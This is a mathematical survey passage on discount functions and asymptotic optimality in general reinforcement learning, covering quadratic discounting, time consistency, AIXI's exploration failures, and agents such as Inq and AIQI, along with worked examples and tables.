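The effective horizon at age k is the number of steps until half the remaining weight is used up. For the weights 1/(k(k+1)), which Hutter calls quadratic, each weight equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), so the sum from step k onward is W_k = 1/k. Half of that is left at step 2k, so the agent's horizon equals its age. For the weights 1/(k ln²k), starting at k = 2, the remaining weight is about 1/ln k. It halves when the logarithm doubles, near step k², so the horizon is roughly k².

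*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) lists an intermediate case, e^(−√k)/√k, whose horizon is about 1.4√k and so grows more slowly than age (Leike's table omits a factor of two).

| Age in steps | γ = 0.99 | e^(−√k)/√k | 1/(k(k+1)) | 1/(k ln²k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69 | 5 | 10 | about 80 |
| 100 | 69 | 14 | 100 | about 9,800 |
| 1,000 | 69 | 44 | 1,000 | about 1 million |
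| 10,000 | 69 | 139 | 10,000 | about 100 million |

With quadratic weights, the project at the start of this section is worth k/(k+N) to an agent of age k, so the agent accepts if N is less than 9k. It turns down a 300-step delay until it is 34 steps old. With the weights 1/(k ln²k), an agent 10 steps old would accept a delay of billions of steps.

### Why a moving window can postpone forever

A simpler way to limit planning is to look a fixed number of steps ahead, moving this window forward at each step. Many chess programs do this. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, show that this method can fail badly. Their agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. The agent gives equal weight to the current step and the next one, and none to anything later.

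At step 1, the agent compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, so it plans to wait and collect at step 2. At step 2, it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. At every step it plans to collect at the next, so it never collects anything. This agent looks only two steps ahead, so the cause isn't extreme patience, as it was in the earlier waiting problem. A geometric agent with γ = 0.9 plans at step 1 to collect at step 3, and it still wants to when step 3 arrives.

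Lattimore and Hutter add that game-playing programs seldom seem to suffer from this, presumably because few games have such rewards.

Weights are time-consistent if the agent never has a reason to change its plan merely because time has passed. A known lifetime gives weight 1 to every step up to a final date m and weight 0 to every later step. These weights are also time-consistent, which is why *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) uses them. But the designer has to know m, and the agent's horizon shrinks as m approaches.

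The classic result comes from an economics paper, *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955), which distinguished two reasons for giving a future pleasure a particular weight. A person may value champagne next 26 September because of how far off the day is, or because it is their birthday. Only the weight based on distance changes as the day approaches.

Strotz then considered someone who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and keeps reconsidering the plan. If the weight depends on the delay d, this person always sticks to the original plan only when the weight has the form c^d for some constant c. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so the person has no reason to revise the plan.

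Other weights based on delay can reverse a preference as time passes. Suppose someone gives money d days away the weight 1/(1 + 0.2d), an example of hyperbolic discounting. Then $110 in 31 days is worth 15.3 and $100 in 30 days is worth 14.3, so this person plans to wait for the larger sum. Thirty days later, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 only 91.7, so the person now prefers the $100.

### Which weights keep an agent to its plans

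*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* summarises Strotz's result as showing that geometric discounting is the only time-consistent kind. That is true only if the weights depend on delay alone. Lattimore and Hutter allow the agent to use a different list of weights at each age. In the version they prove in *General Time Consistent Discounting* (2013), let d(k,t) be the weight that the agent gives to date t when its age is k. Its plans are time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a positive number α_k such that

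d(k,t) = α_k · d(1,t) for every t ≥ k.

In other words, growing older may rescale all the remaining weights by the same factor but must not change their ratios. Rescaling doesn't change any choice, so the condition is sufficient. To see why it is necessary, suppose an agent uses γ = 0.5 at step 1 and γ = 0.9 from step 2 onward, and can have 0.7 at step 2 or 1 at step 3. At step 1, a reward at step 3 has half the weight of one at step 2, so the agent plans to take the 0.7. At step 2, that ratio has risen to 0.9, so the agent waits for the 1. Whenever the ratio between two dates' weights changes with age, a similar conflict can be constructed by setting the later reward to 1 and the earlier reward between the old and new ratios.

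Strotz's result follows in discrete time. If the weights depend only on delay and their ratios can't change with age, each weight must be the same multiple of the one before it, which makes them geometric.

An agent therefore can't become more patient by raising its γ at each step and applying the new γ to its whole future. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* studies such agents and treats the problem as a game because the agent has a different objective at each step.

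Quadratic weights also make an agent more patient with age, but its plans stay consistent over time. Moving a reward from date k to date k+1 multiplies its weight by k/(k+2), which is 0.98 at k = 100 and 0.998 at k = 1,000. Each factor depends only on the date, so the agent uses the same factors in its plans at every age.

In a single survey, such an agent could look just like a hyperbolic discounter. It prefers $110 on day k+1 to $100 on day k only if k is above 20. On day 5, it would take $100 at once over $110 the next day, but it would also choose $110 on day 36 over $100 on day 35. The hyperbolic discounter gives the same two answers. They differ when day 35 arrives, because the hyperbolic discounter then takes the $100, while the quadratic agent still prefers to wait.

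Strotz describes two remedies for people whose weights are inconsistent. They can bind themselves in advance, for example by joining a Christmas savings club, or they can consider only plans they will carry out. Lattimore and Hutter model the second remedy as a game in which the agent at each step is a separate player, and prove that an equilibrium exists under mild conditions.

With the two-step window, this game has exactly two equilibria. In one, the agent would collect only at odd steps. It takes the 1/2 at step 1 because it predicts that it would wait at step 2. In the other, it would collect only at even steps, so it waits at step 1 and gets 2/3 at step 2. The agent no longer postpones forever, but the theory doesn't determine which equilibrium it should follow. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as another reason to choose consistent weights from the start.

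Small inconsistencies do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss, as judged at the first step, by the total change in the weights from each age to the next. If an agent has quadratic weights but can compute only 100 steps ahead, it loses at most about 0.005 by changing plans, on a scale where the weights add up to one. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) reports simulations of an agent with geometric, hyperbolic and power weights in a simple MDP, which reproduced several of the theoretical predictions.

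### Three streams of rewards

A long-lived agent's value can settle down even though its average reward doesn't, and the reverse can also happen.

The running average of the earlier stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … converges to 1/2, but with geometric weights V_k alternates forever between 1/(1+γ) and γ/(1+γ).

With quadratic weights, the value at the first step is

V₁ = 1/(1·2) + 1/(3·4) + 1/(5·6) + … = ln 2,

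or about 0.693, and V₂ is 0.386. The values at steps 11 and 12 are 0.523 and 0.479, and those at steps 101 and 102 are 0.502 and 0.498. The distance from 1/2 shrinks roughly like 1/(4k), because each reward has a smaller and smaller share of the remaining weight.

The contrast is greater if the runs get longer, with one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on. By the time a run lasts 1,000 steps, the agent is about 500,000 steps old, so one run hardly affects the running average, which still converges to 1/2. But an agent with γ = 0.99 looks only about 69 steps ahead, so its value at the start of such a run is almost exactly 1 or 0. The quadratic agent's horizon covers hundreds of runs, and its value converges to 1/2.

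Now let each run be twice as long as the last: one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on. As we saw earlier, the running average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. The quadratically weighted average doesn't converge either. When a run of 1s starts at step k, it lasts until step 2k − 1 and has half of the remaining weight. The following 0s have a quarter, the next 1s an eighth, and so on. The total share of the 1s is therefore 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3 at the start of a run of 1s, and 1/3 at the start of a run of 0s.

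The weights 1/(k ln²k) do make the value converge. At step 2^m, the remaining weight is roughly proportional to 1/m, so the run that starts there has a weight roughly proportional to 1/m − 1/(m+1). These are the quadratic weights again, with runs in place of steps, and the value converges to 1/2 for the same reason as in the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, …. But it converges extremely slowly, and is still about 0.525 at step 1,024 and 0.512 around step one million. It stays within 0.001 of 1/2 only after about 10⁷⁵ steps.

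| Rewards | Running average | Geometric value | Quadratic value | Value with 1/(k ln²k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1/2 | between γ/(1+γ) and 1/(1+γ) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 1/2 | between 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of 1, 2, 4, 8, … | between 1/3 and 2/3 | between 0 and 1 | between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 |

### When one limit guarantees the other

Hutter's theorems explain the table. Let A_m be the average of the first m rewards, with all rewards bounded. For any discount sequence of the kind described above, if A_m and V_k both converge as m and k go to infinity, their limits are equal. This holds for every reward stream, whether or not it comes from an MDP.

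The proof uses the ratio W_k/w_k, which Hutter calls the quasi-horizon: the number of steps the remaining weight would last if used up at the current rate. It is 1/(1−γ) for geometric weights, k+1 for quadratic weights and about k ln k for the weights 1/(k ln²k). Its growth relative to the agent's age is what matters.

- If W_k/w_k grows at least in proportion to k, then A_m → α implies V_k → α.
- If W_k/w_k grows at most in proportion to k, then V_k → α implies A_m → α.

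Quadratic weights satisfy both conditions, so either both limits exist or neither does. The same is true of weights k^(−1−ε) for any ε > 0, which give a half-weight horizon of about (2^(1/ε) − 1) times the agent's age. Geometric weights satisfy only the second condition, and the weights 1/(k ln²k) satisfy only the first.

The reason is easiest to see when every reward is 0 or 1. If the running average settles, each run of identical rewards must be short compared with the agent's age. A horizon at least proportional to age then covers many runs, so the discounted value settles too. Conversely, if the discounted value settles, runs must be short compared with the horizon. If the horizon grows no faster than age, those runs are also short compared with age, so the average settles.

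For the first implication, Hutter rewrites V_k as a combination of running averages. If all the running averages from step k−1 onward are within ε of α, then V_k is within

(1 + 2k·w_k/W_k) · ε

of α. With quadratic weights, this is less than 3ε at every age. With geometric weights, it is (1 + 2(1−γ)k)ε, which grows without bound as the agent ages, so the bound becomes useless.

Neither condition can be weakened, because for every non-increasing sequence that violates one of them, Hutter constructs a stream for which the corresponding implication fails. The weights also must be non-increasing. If only even dates had weight, the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … would have a value of 0 and an average of 1/2.

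The Hardy–Littlewood theorem in the previous section does not need these conditions, because it concerns value measured from the first step as γ goes to one. Here the discount sequence is fixed and the starting point moves, so the result depends on the sequence.

### Does patience have to grow?

Hutter recommends quadratic discounting because it doesn't require the designer to choose a lifespan or a γ. It also seems natural for people. Hutter suggests that someone aged k rarely plans more than about k years ahead, and Lattimore and Hutter note that children plan months or at most a few years ahead, while adults think about retirement. A longer horizon can also help an agent that has to learn, since it leaves more time for new information to be useful.

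However, the quadratic agent is very short-sighted at first, and some early choices are permanent. In the earlier waiting problem, switching at step k gives a reward of (k−1)/k at every step from then on. With quadratic weights, this is worth (k−1)/k² at the first step, which is largest at k = 2. The agent therefore switches at step 2 and gets 1/2 per step forever, whereas a geometric agent with γ = 0.99 waits until step 10 and gets 0.9. Hutter's theorem still holds, since the quadratic agent's value and its average reward both converge to 1/2. But agreement between two measures of the same reward stream doesn't show that the agent chose a good one.

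If the agent's clock started at 100 instead of 1, the agent would switch on its eleventh step and get 10/11 per step. But the starting age is then an arbitrary setting, much as γ was. Its effect shrinks as the agent ages, unless an early choice can't be undone.

An agent that grows more patient with age also violates Koopmans's stationarity condition, because it can choose differently at different ages between the same smaller reward now and larger reward later. Even in a small MDP, the best action may depend on the agent's age as well as the state. The agent then can't use one table of values for all ages, as an agent with geometric discounting can.

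Another option, which Lattimore and Hutter attribute to Legg and Hutter, is to use no discounting and build any preference about timing into the rewards. The environment must then make the rewards still to come shrink towards zero, so that the total stays finite. Lattimore and Hutter find this elegant, but point out that an explicit discount lets the designer directly control how far ahead the agent looks.

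A horizon that grows in proportion to age can also make learning harder. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, consider agents that must learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. With geometric weights, some policy is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning its shortfall from the best value still available goes to zero on average over time. No policy achieves this with the weights 1/(k(k+1)).

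## A reward that appears only after a long run of losses

At every step, an agent can play up for a reward of 1/2 or down for a reward of 1/4. In the ordinary environment these rewards never change, so the agent should always play up. In a twin environment the rewards start out the same, but if the agent plays down enough times in a row, the reward for down becomes 1 at every later step. The two environments look identical until the agent has finished such a run, so it can find out which one it is in only by accepting a long series of losses, each 1/4 relative to playing up.

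Lattimore and Hutter use pairs of environments like this to show that a far-sighted agent may be unable to learn to act well in both. As in the previous section, the discount sequence is fixed and time goes to infinity.

### Two standards for learning in the limit

Let V*_t be the best value that any policy could achieve from where the agent stands at step t, and let V_t be the value of the agent's own policy from there. The agent's shortfall is L_t = V*_t − V_t. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if, in every one of them,

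L_t → 0 as t → ∞.

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every one of them,

(L₁ + L₂ + … + L_n)/n → 0 as n → ∞.

An agent whose shortfall is 1/2 at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and zero at all other steps, meets the weak standard but not the strong one. If chance plays a part, the convergence must happen with probability one.

Both values are divided by the weight that remains at step t. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) points out that without this division, the value of every policy would go to zero and every agent would pass. Even with the division, an agent caught in a trap can pass.

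The class contains every environment that a computer program could simulate, with no assumption that states repeat or that mistakes can be undone. Most other standards of optimality fail in a class this broad. Leike examines eight standards in his thesis and concludes that only asymptotic optimality is objective, achievable and not trivial. No agent can act optimally from the first step, since it doesn't yet know its environment. Pareto optimality requires that no other policy do at least as well everywhere and better somewhere, but this excludes no policy, because for any policy some environment rewards exactly its choices and punishes all others. Bayes optimality depends on the agent's prior beliefs.

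### When testing takes half a lifetime

Suppose a deterministic agent has the weights 1/(k(k+1)), so that its half-weight horizon equals its age. There is one twin for each date T, and in it the agent has to play down from some step t after T until step 2t.

In the ordinary environment, a run from t to 2t takes up half of the weight remaining at step t. The agent gives up 1/4 per step over that half, so its shortfall at step t is 1/8. The run also makes up half of the agent's first 2t steps, and the average shortfall over those steps is at least about 1/16. (Lattimore and Hutter use a cruder bound of 1/64, which is enough for the proof.) If the agent makes infinitely many such runs, its average shortfall keeps returning to at least about 1/16, so it isn't weakly optimal.

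A weakly optimal agent must therefore begin its last full run at some point. Now put the same agent in a twin whose date T is later than that. It sees the same rewards as before, makes the same choices and never finds the better reward, so its value is at most 1/2. Starting a run at once would be worth

½ · ¼ + ½ · 1 = 5/8.

The agent forfeits at least 1/8 at every step after T, so its average shortfall can't go to zero. No deterministic policy is weakly optimal in both the ordinary environment and all its twins. This holds even for policies that no computer could carry out, because the twin only has to contain the number T and doesn't have to simulate the agent.

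With geometric discounting, testing can be worthwhile for the agent. At γ = 0.99, a run of 69 steps uses up half of the remaining discount weight, so we can let the twin require 69 losing steps before the reward appears.

| For a test that begins at step 1,000,000 | γ = 0.99 | 1/(k(k+1)) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the test, in steps | 69 | 1,000,000 |
| Shortfall when the test begins | 1/8 | 1/8 |
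| Average shortfall that the test causes by its end | 0.00002 | 1/16 |
| Loss in the twin from never testing | 1/8 | 1/8 |

During a test, both agents lose the same share of their value. But the geometric agent can test at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on forever, and its average shortfall still goes to zero. The other agent's tests get longer in proportion to its age, so if it keeps testing, its average shortfall does not go to zero. More patience therefore makes the guarantee impossible, even though a patient agent has more to gain from finding the reward.

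A long horizon causes the problem only if it keeps growing. At γ = 0.999999, the test would take about 693,000 steps, which is a vanishing fraction of an unlimited lifetime.

No deterministic agent can meet the strong standard in either case. Every test causes a shortfall of 1/8 when it begins, so the agent would have to stop testing, and it would then fail the standard in some twin. Lattimore and Hutter prove this for every discount sequence that a computer can calculate.

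### Exploring in bursts

Finding one hidden reward is easier than learning an arbitrary environment. For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that is weakly optimal in every deterministic computable environment. It keeps a numbered list of these environments and normally acts optimally for the first one that fits everything it has seen. At each step t, it has a 1/t probability of starting a burst of exploration, in which it acts at random for about log t steps. By step one million, it has explored for only about 100 steps.

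The proof has three main steps.

1. The agent moves down its list only when an environment makes a wrong prediction, and it can't move past the true one. It therefore eventually settles on a single model.
2. Suppose that acting on this model remained clearly worse than the true optimum for a substantial share of the time. Then infinitely many bursts would begin at such moments.
3. In each of these bursts, the agent has some fixed chance of taking the truly optimal actions for a whole effective horizon. That would produce an observation that the model gets wrong, because otherwise the model would have recommended something just as good. With infinitely many chances this is certain to happen, which contradicts the first step.

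The third step needs a fixed horizon, so that the bursts eventually outgrow it. To rule out an average shortfall of 0.1 at γ = 0.99, the proof uses bursts of 368 steps, and bursts reach that length only at about step 10¹⁶⁰. At γ = 0.999, they become long enough only at about step 10¹⁶⁰⁰. The agent is weakly optimal for every γ below one, but the time at which the argument begins to apply goes to infinity as γ goes to one.

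Lattimore and Hutter expected the positive result to extend to horizons that grow more slowly than log t, and the negative one to horizons that grow at least in proportion to t. They left the range in between open. BayesExp, an agent from Lattimore's 2013 thesis, covers much of that range. It acts on its current beliefs unless it expects to learn enough from exploring, in which case it explores for a full horizon. In Leike's version of the theorem, BayesExp is weakly optimal if, roughly speaking, its horizon grows more slowly than its age. The theorem also covers environments with chance events.

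### An environment that simulates the agent

None of these agents can run on a computer. For any deterministic policy that a program can carry out, there is an environment that runs the same program to predict the agent's action and gives a reward of 1 only for a different action. The agent gets 0 at every step, while a policy that always chose a different action would get 1, so the agent's average shortfall is 1 whatever the discount sequence.

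Lattimore and Hutter left open whether randomised policies would do better. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, note that a simple change extends the argument to these policies, at least for the strong standard. The environment can't predict a random choice, but it can compute the agent's probabilities and reward the less likely action. With two actions, the agent's expected reward is then at most about 1/2 per step when 1 is available. Its shortfall stays near 1/2 or above, so it fails the weak standard as well.

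How much this matters depends on where the agent will be used. The hostile environment is about as complex as the agent itself, and Lattimore and Hutter think the world in general is not adversarial in this way. An environment containing other learning agents might be. They also point out that their burst agent needs only a computer and a source of random numbers if the class of environments is small enough to list, such as finite MDPs with deterministic transitions and rational rewards.

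### Why AIXI stops exploring

AIXI is an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. It gives every computable environment a prior probability, with more for environments that have shorter programs, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then takes the actions with the highest expected discounted value under its current beliefs. In symbols, it acts optimally in the mixture

ξ = Σ w(ν) ν,

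where w(ν) is the probability of environment ν.

Such an agent explores whenever it expects to gain more reward than it loses by doing so. In 2010, Laurent Orseau disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal. The conjecture fails because in some environments AIXI eventually stops exploring for good. The result applies to every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over this class.

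The up-and-down example shows how this can happen. Suppose a Bayesian agent believes with probability p that it is in the twin, and that a test takes n steps. With g = γⁿ, testing is worth

(1−g)/4 + g(1+p)/2,

since the agent gets 1/4 per step during the test and afterwards either 1 or 1/2. This is more than the 1/2 from always playing up only if p is above (1/g − 1)/2. For a 69-step test at γ = 0.99, p must be above 1/2. An agent with p = 1/3 never tests, and because playing up produces no evidence either way, p stays at 1/3 forever. By its own beliefs, the agent is making the best choice at every step. If it is in the twin, it loses half of the available reward.

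Greater patience lowers the threshold for p if the length of the test is fixed. At γ = 0.999, the agent runs the same 69-step test whenever p is above about 0.036. But if the test always takes up half of the remaining weight, as it does for the agent whose horizon grows with its age, the threshold stays at 1/2.

AIXI learns to predict what follows from the actions it takes, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that this may help it little. For any computable policy, the paper constructs a "dogmatic" prior that keeps AIXI following it. Most of the weight goes to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives a reward of 0 forever once it deviates. The remaining share, about ε, goes to an ordinary mixture of all environments. Deviating then has an expected value below ε, so AIXI follows the policy as long as it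 expects more than ε from doing so. No evidence it sees in that time can shift weight between the two parts of the prior, because they make identical predictions until it deviates.

For example, suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each correct guess of the next bit in a sequence, and the policy guesses only every third bit correctly. AIXI with this prior gets an average reward of 1/3, less than the 1/2 it would expect from tossing a coin.

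The threat works only on agents that care about the future. If AIXI looks just one step ahead, it predicts sequences well under any such prior, because later punishments don't affect its choices. A different construction requires a limited lifetime. If the agent cares about only the first m steps, some prior makes all policies equally good. That prior is specific to m and stops working if the lifetime is extended.

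A growing horizon is an advantage in environments where the agent can recover from its mistakes. Leike and Hutter cite an earlier theorem of Hutter's about ergodic MDPs, in which the agent can always get back to any state. By this theorem, the Bayes-optimal agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for this class if its horizon grows without bound. Any useful test in a given finite MDP takes a limited time, so the reward lost during it becomes negligible as the horizon grows, while the benefit lasts.

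The theorem gives a stronger property, called self-optimising, which means that the shortfall goes to zero after every possible history, including those produced by another policy. Hutter proved in 2002 that if any policy is self-optimising for a class of environments, the Bayes-optimal policy is too. No policy is self-optimising for the class of all computable environments.

*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) avoids the problem in another way, by restricting the class of environments. An optimistic agent acts as if it were in the most favourable environment that it hasn't ruled out. In a finite class of deterministic environments, its predictions can fail only finitely many times. With infinitely many twins, however, there is always another whose date T has yet to come, so an optimistic agent in the ordinary environment would keep testing forever.

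### What coin tosses change

The Thompson sampling agent that Leike studies draws a hypothesis at random and acts on it for an effective horizon, the number of steps that covers all but a small share ε_t of the remaining discount weight. It then draws again. With ε_t = 0.1, the horizon is 230 steps at γ = 0.99. With the weights 1/(k(k+1)), the agent keeps the same hypothesis until it is ten times as old as at the draw.

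The theorem holds for any discount sequence with a finite sum, however fast the horizon grows. It guarantees that the shortfall converges in mean, meaning that its expected value at step t goes to zero as t goes to infinity. Equivalently, the probability of a shortfall larger than any given size goes to zero. This is a different kind of guarantee from the one ruled out by the impossibility result for the weights 1/(k(k+1)), so the two results are consistent.

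If the agent is in one of the twins, nothing it sees counts against that twin, so each draw has at least some fixed chance of picking it, and the agent eventually makes the long run and finds the reward. In the ordinary environment, each failed run rules out all the twins whose dates have passed. The probability left on the remaining twins keeps shrinking, so the agent is less and less likely to be in the middle of a test at any given step. But it never stops testing, and every test causes a large shortfall, so in a single lifetime the shortfall doesn't converge, and with these weights neither does its average.

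A randomised agent may be able to meet the strong standard. A deterministic agent that is about to start a 69-step test is certain to lose 1/8, but a randomised agent can decide at each step whether to go on. If it plays down with probability t^(−1/69) at step t, the chance of 69 such steps in a row is about 1/t. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, the agent eventually completes a run with probability one. Its chance of playing down at any given step still goes to zero, and so does its expected loss, though the chance of playing down falls to 1% only at about step 10¹³⁸.

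Cohen and his co-authors built an agent called Inq, for "inquisitive reinforcement learner", that does something similar in every computable environment, including those with chance events. At each step, Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m, each planned to yield as much information as possible about the environment. It takes the next action of an expedition with a probability proportional to the information it expects from the whole expedition, up to a cap of 1/(m²(m+1)). To finish a five-step expedition, it must choose the next action five times, with a probability of at most 1/150 each time.

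Inq's prior contains finite uncertainty, so the agent can gain only a finite amount of information. Its probability of exploring therefore goes to zero, but only as it runs out of things to learn. In the end, Inq can predict the results of any plan over any fixed number of steps. Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal with probability one if its horizon is bounded. A horizon is bounded if, for every ε > 0, there is a number of steps m, the same at every age, such that less than a fraction ε of the remaining discount weight lies more than m steps ahead. Geometric discounting has this property.

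They also compared a simplified Inq with other agents in simulated grids that had a single source of reward. At γ = 0.99, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling on a 10-by-10 grid. On a 20-by-20 grid, it matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling, which often sampled a model that placed the reward beyond its planning range and then moved at random.

### Does a randomised agent need a bounded horizon?

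The proof for Inq fails when the horizon grows. Inq's predictions become accurate for the next 100 steps and for the next 1,000, but they may never become accurate for as many steps ahead as Inq has already taken. Cohen and colleagues "tenuously suspect" that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, but they leave the question open.

The up-and-down environments can't settle the question, because under the weights 1/(k(k+1)) a randomised agent can meet the strong standard in all of them. The agent divides time into blocks, each running from step 2^i to step 2^(i+1), and starts each block by playing down. After every step it has a small chance of switching to up for the rest of the block, chosen so that it plays down for the whole block with probability 1/i. These probabilities again have an infinite sum, so the agent completes infinitely many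 runs of down and finds the reward in any twin.

At any moment in a run, however, the agent expects to continue for at most about 1/ln i of the block's length. In the ordinary environment, the rest of this run and all later tests together lower the agent's value by at most about 3/(4 ln i). This bound goes to zero as i grows, though extremely slowly, so the agent is strongly optimal there too.

In a run that it completes, this agent earns only 1/4 per step for half of its life so far. Its shortfall under the definition still stays small, because V_t averages over coins that the agent hasn't tossed yet, and at each step it will probably stop soon. If it tossed all its coins on the first day and we computed V_t from the results, it would be a deterministic agent, and Lattimore and Hutter's argument would apply to it. So whether patience rules out learning depends partly on whether we judge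 the agent by what it could expect at each step or by what then happened.

### An agent without a model

All the agents so far form beliefs about their environment and plan with them. Much of practical reinforcement learning instead estimates directly how much reward will follow each action. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the first agent of this type with an asymptotic guarantee in general environments. The agent, AIQI, predicts the discounted reward it will collect after each action and takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a fixed probability τ it acts at random.

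Because τ never falls to zero, AIQI can't be exactly optimal in the limit. But for any ε > 0, there are settings that eventually keep its shortfall at or below ε, with probability one. Each γ needs its own agent because the required settings become more demanding as γ approaches one. The theorem requires τ to be at most ε(1−γ)/10, so with ε = 0.1 the agent may act at random on at most one step in 10,000 at γ = 0.99 and one in 100,000 at γ = 0.999. The number of steps of reward it has to predict rises from 917 to about 11,500.

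The proof also assumes that the possibilities AIQI considers include the true distribution of its own future rewards. This "grain of truth" condition is hard to satisfy because those rewards depend on AIQI's own behaviour, which depends on its predictions. A known solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the device.

Kim and Lee extend the result from geometric discounting to sequences whose weights eventually shrink by at least a fixed factor at every step. This condition keeps the horizon bounded, which Inq's theorem also requires. It excludes the weights 1/(k(k+1)), because the ratio of successive weights, k/(k+2), approaches one.

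| Agent | Discounting | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Burst agent | geometric | average goes to zero |
| BayesExp | horizon grows more slowly than age | average goes to zero |
| Thompson sampling | any weights with a finite sum | expected value goes to zero |
| Inq | bounded horizon | goes to zero |
| AIQI | geometric or faster | eventually at most ε |

The burst agent's result covers only deterministic environments. The others also allow for chance.

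AIQI can fail when it has to learn from another policy's behaviour, so it isn't self-optimising. Suppose a task consists of short episodes with a reward only at the end. The reward is 1 if every action in the episode was a, 0 if the agent began with a but later switched, and 0.3 if it began with any other action. An earlier policy generated the history, and it kept playing a to the end in only 15% of the episodes it began with a. Beginning with a therefore earned 0.15 on average, compared with 0.3 for beginning with something else. AIQI learns these averages, so it avoids a, although always playing a would earn 1. AIXI learns how the environment works rather than how well the earlier policy did. If it has learned the rules, it can work out that the average was low because the earlier policy usually stopped playing a before the end.

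## A door that may lead to a trap

An agent receives a reward of 0.1 per step. At any time it can go through a door into a trap, where it collects a single reward of 1 and receives nothing afterwards. Entering at once has a normalised value of 1−γ and staying has a value of 0.1, so the agent enters only if γ is below 0.9. Entering is worth five times as much as staying at γ = 0.5, but only a tenth as much at γ = 0.99.

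Patience also protects the agent against a known risk. Suppose a safe action pays 0.5 per step, and a risky one pays 0.6 but each time has a one in a thousand chance of ending in a trap that pays 0. Always taking the risky action has a normalised value of

0.6(1−γ)/(1−0.999γ),

which is 0.546 at γ = 0.99 and 0.300 at γ = 0.999. The safe action is better for every γ above about 0.995. In any finite MDP, an agent that knows the rules and has a γ above the Blackwell threshold never takes an action that lowers the best value it can reach in the limit as γ goes to one. It therefore never enters an avoidable trap.

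But the agent has to know where the traps are.

### Two worlds that look the same

Now suppose staying gives a reward of 1/2 per step. Going through the door gives 1 per step in the good world and 0 per step in the bad world, starting immediately and continuing forever. The agent doesn't know which world it is in and can't learn anything about this by staying.

Until the agent opens the door, it behaves the same way in both worlds. Let τ be the number of steps it stays before opening the door, and let x be the expected value of γ^τ, counting 0 if it never opens. Its normalised value is then 1/2 + x/2 in the good world, where the best possible is 1, and (1−x)/2 in the bad world, where the best possible is 1/2. The two regrets are

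(1−x)/2 in the good world and x/2 in the bad world.

The regrets in the two worlds add up to 1/2 for every policy and every γ, so however patient the agent is, its regret is at least 1/4 in one of them. It can get exactly 1/4 in both by tossing a coin at the start to decide whether to open the door, or by waiting until half its discount weight is used up and then opening it.

Kosoy treats an agent as having learned its environment if its total regret grows more slowly than its horizon, 1/(1−γ). Equivalently, its normalised regret goes to zero as γ goes to one. A set of environments is learnable if some choice of policy for each γ achieves this in all of them. Either of the two worlds is learnable on its own, because the agent can use the best policy for that world, but the pair isn't. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025)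 calls a version without the option of staying the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

The difficulty comes partly from the definition of regret, which compares the agent with a policy that knows which world the agent is in. If there is only one world, and a fair coin decides where the door leads when the agent opens it, then even the best-informed policy can't expect more than 1/2. Every policy then has zero regret, although the agent faces the same odds.

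Suppose instead that in the bad world the agent can get back after N steps. If it opens the door at once, it learns which world it is in, and if the world is bad it loses (1−γ^N)/2. With rewards between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most 1−γ^N from any mistake that takes N steps to undo, and this bound goes to zero as γ goes to one.

| γ | Regret from opening a bad door, return after 100 steps | Regret from opening a bad door, no return |
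|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.317 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.048 | 0.5 |
| 0.9999 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

At γ = 0.99, the delay reduces the agent's discounted return by more than half as much as the trap does. For an agent with a fixed γ, traps differ from slow recoveries only in degree, and the distinction becomes sharp only in the limit as γ approaches 1.

Traps don't always make a set of environments unlearnable, either. Suppose the door has a dirty window, and the agent can see what is behind the door by cleaning the window for N steps, during which it earns nothing. The agent then loses at most 1−γ^N in either world. The bad world still contains a trap, but the agent can detect it without falling in.

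### Why an asymptotically optimal agent opens the door

Asymptotic optimality, where γ stays fixed and time goes to infinity, leads to a different conclusion about the door because it compares the agent's value only with the best value still available.

An agent that never opens the door has a shortfall of 1/2 at every step in the good world, so it fails both the strong and the weak standard. An agent that has opened the door has no shortfall in either world, even the bad one, where every policy now earns 0. An agent must therefore open the door with probability one to meet either standard in both worlds.

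| Policy | Regret, good world | Regret, bad world | Final shortfall, good world | Final shortfall, bad world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never open | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Open at once | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Open after one half-weight horizon | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

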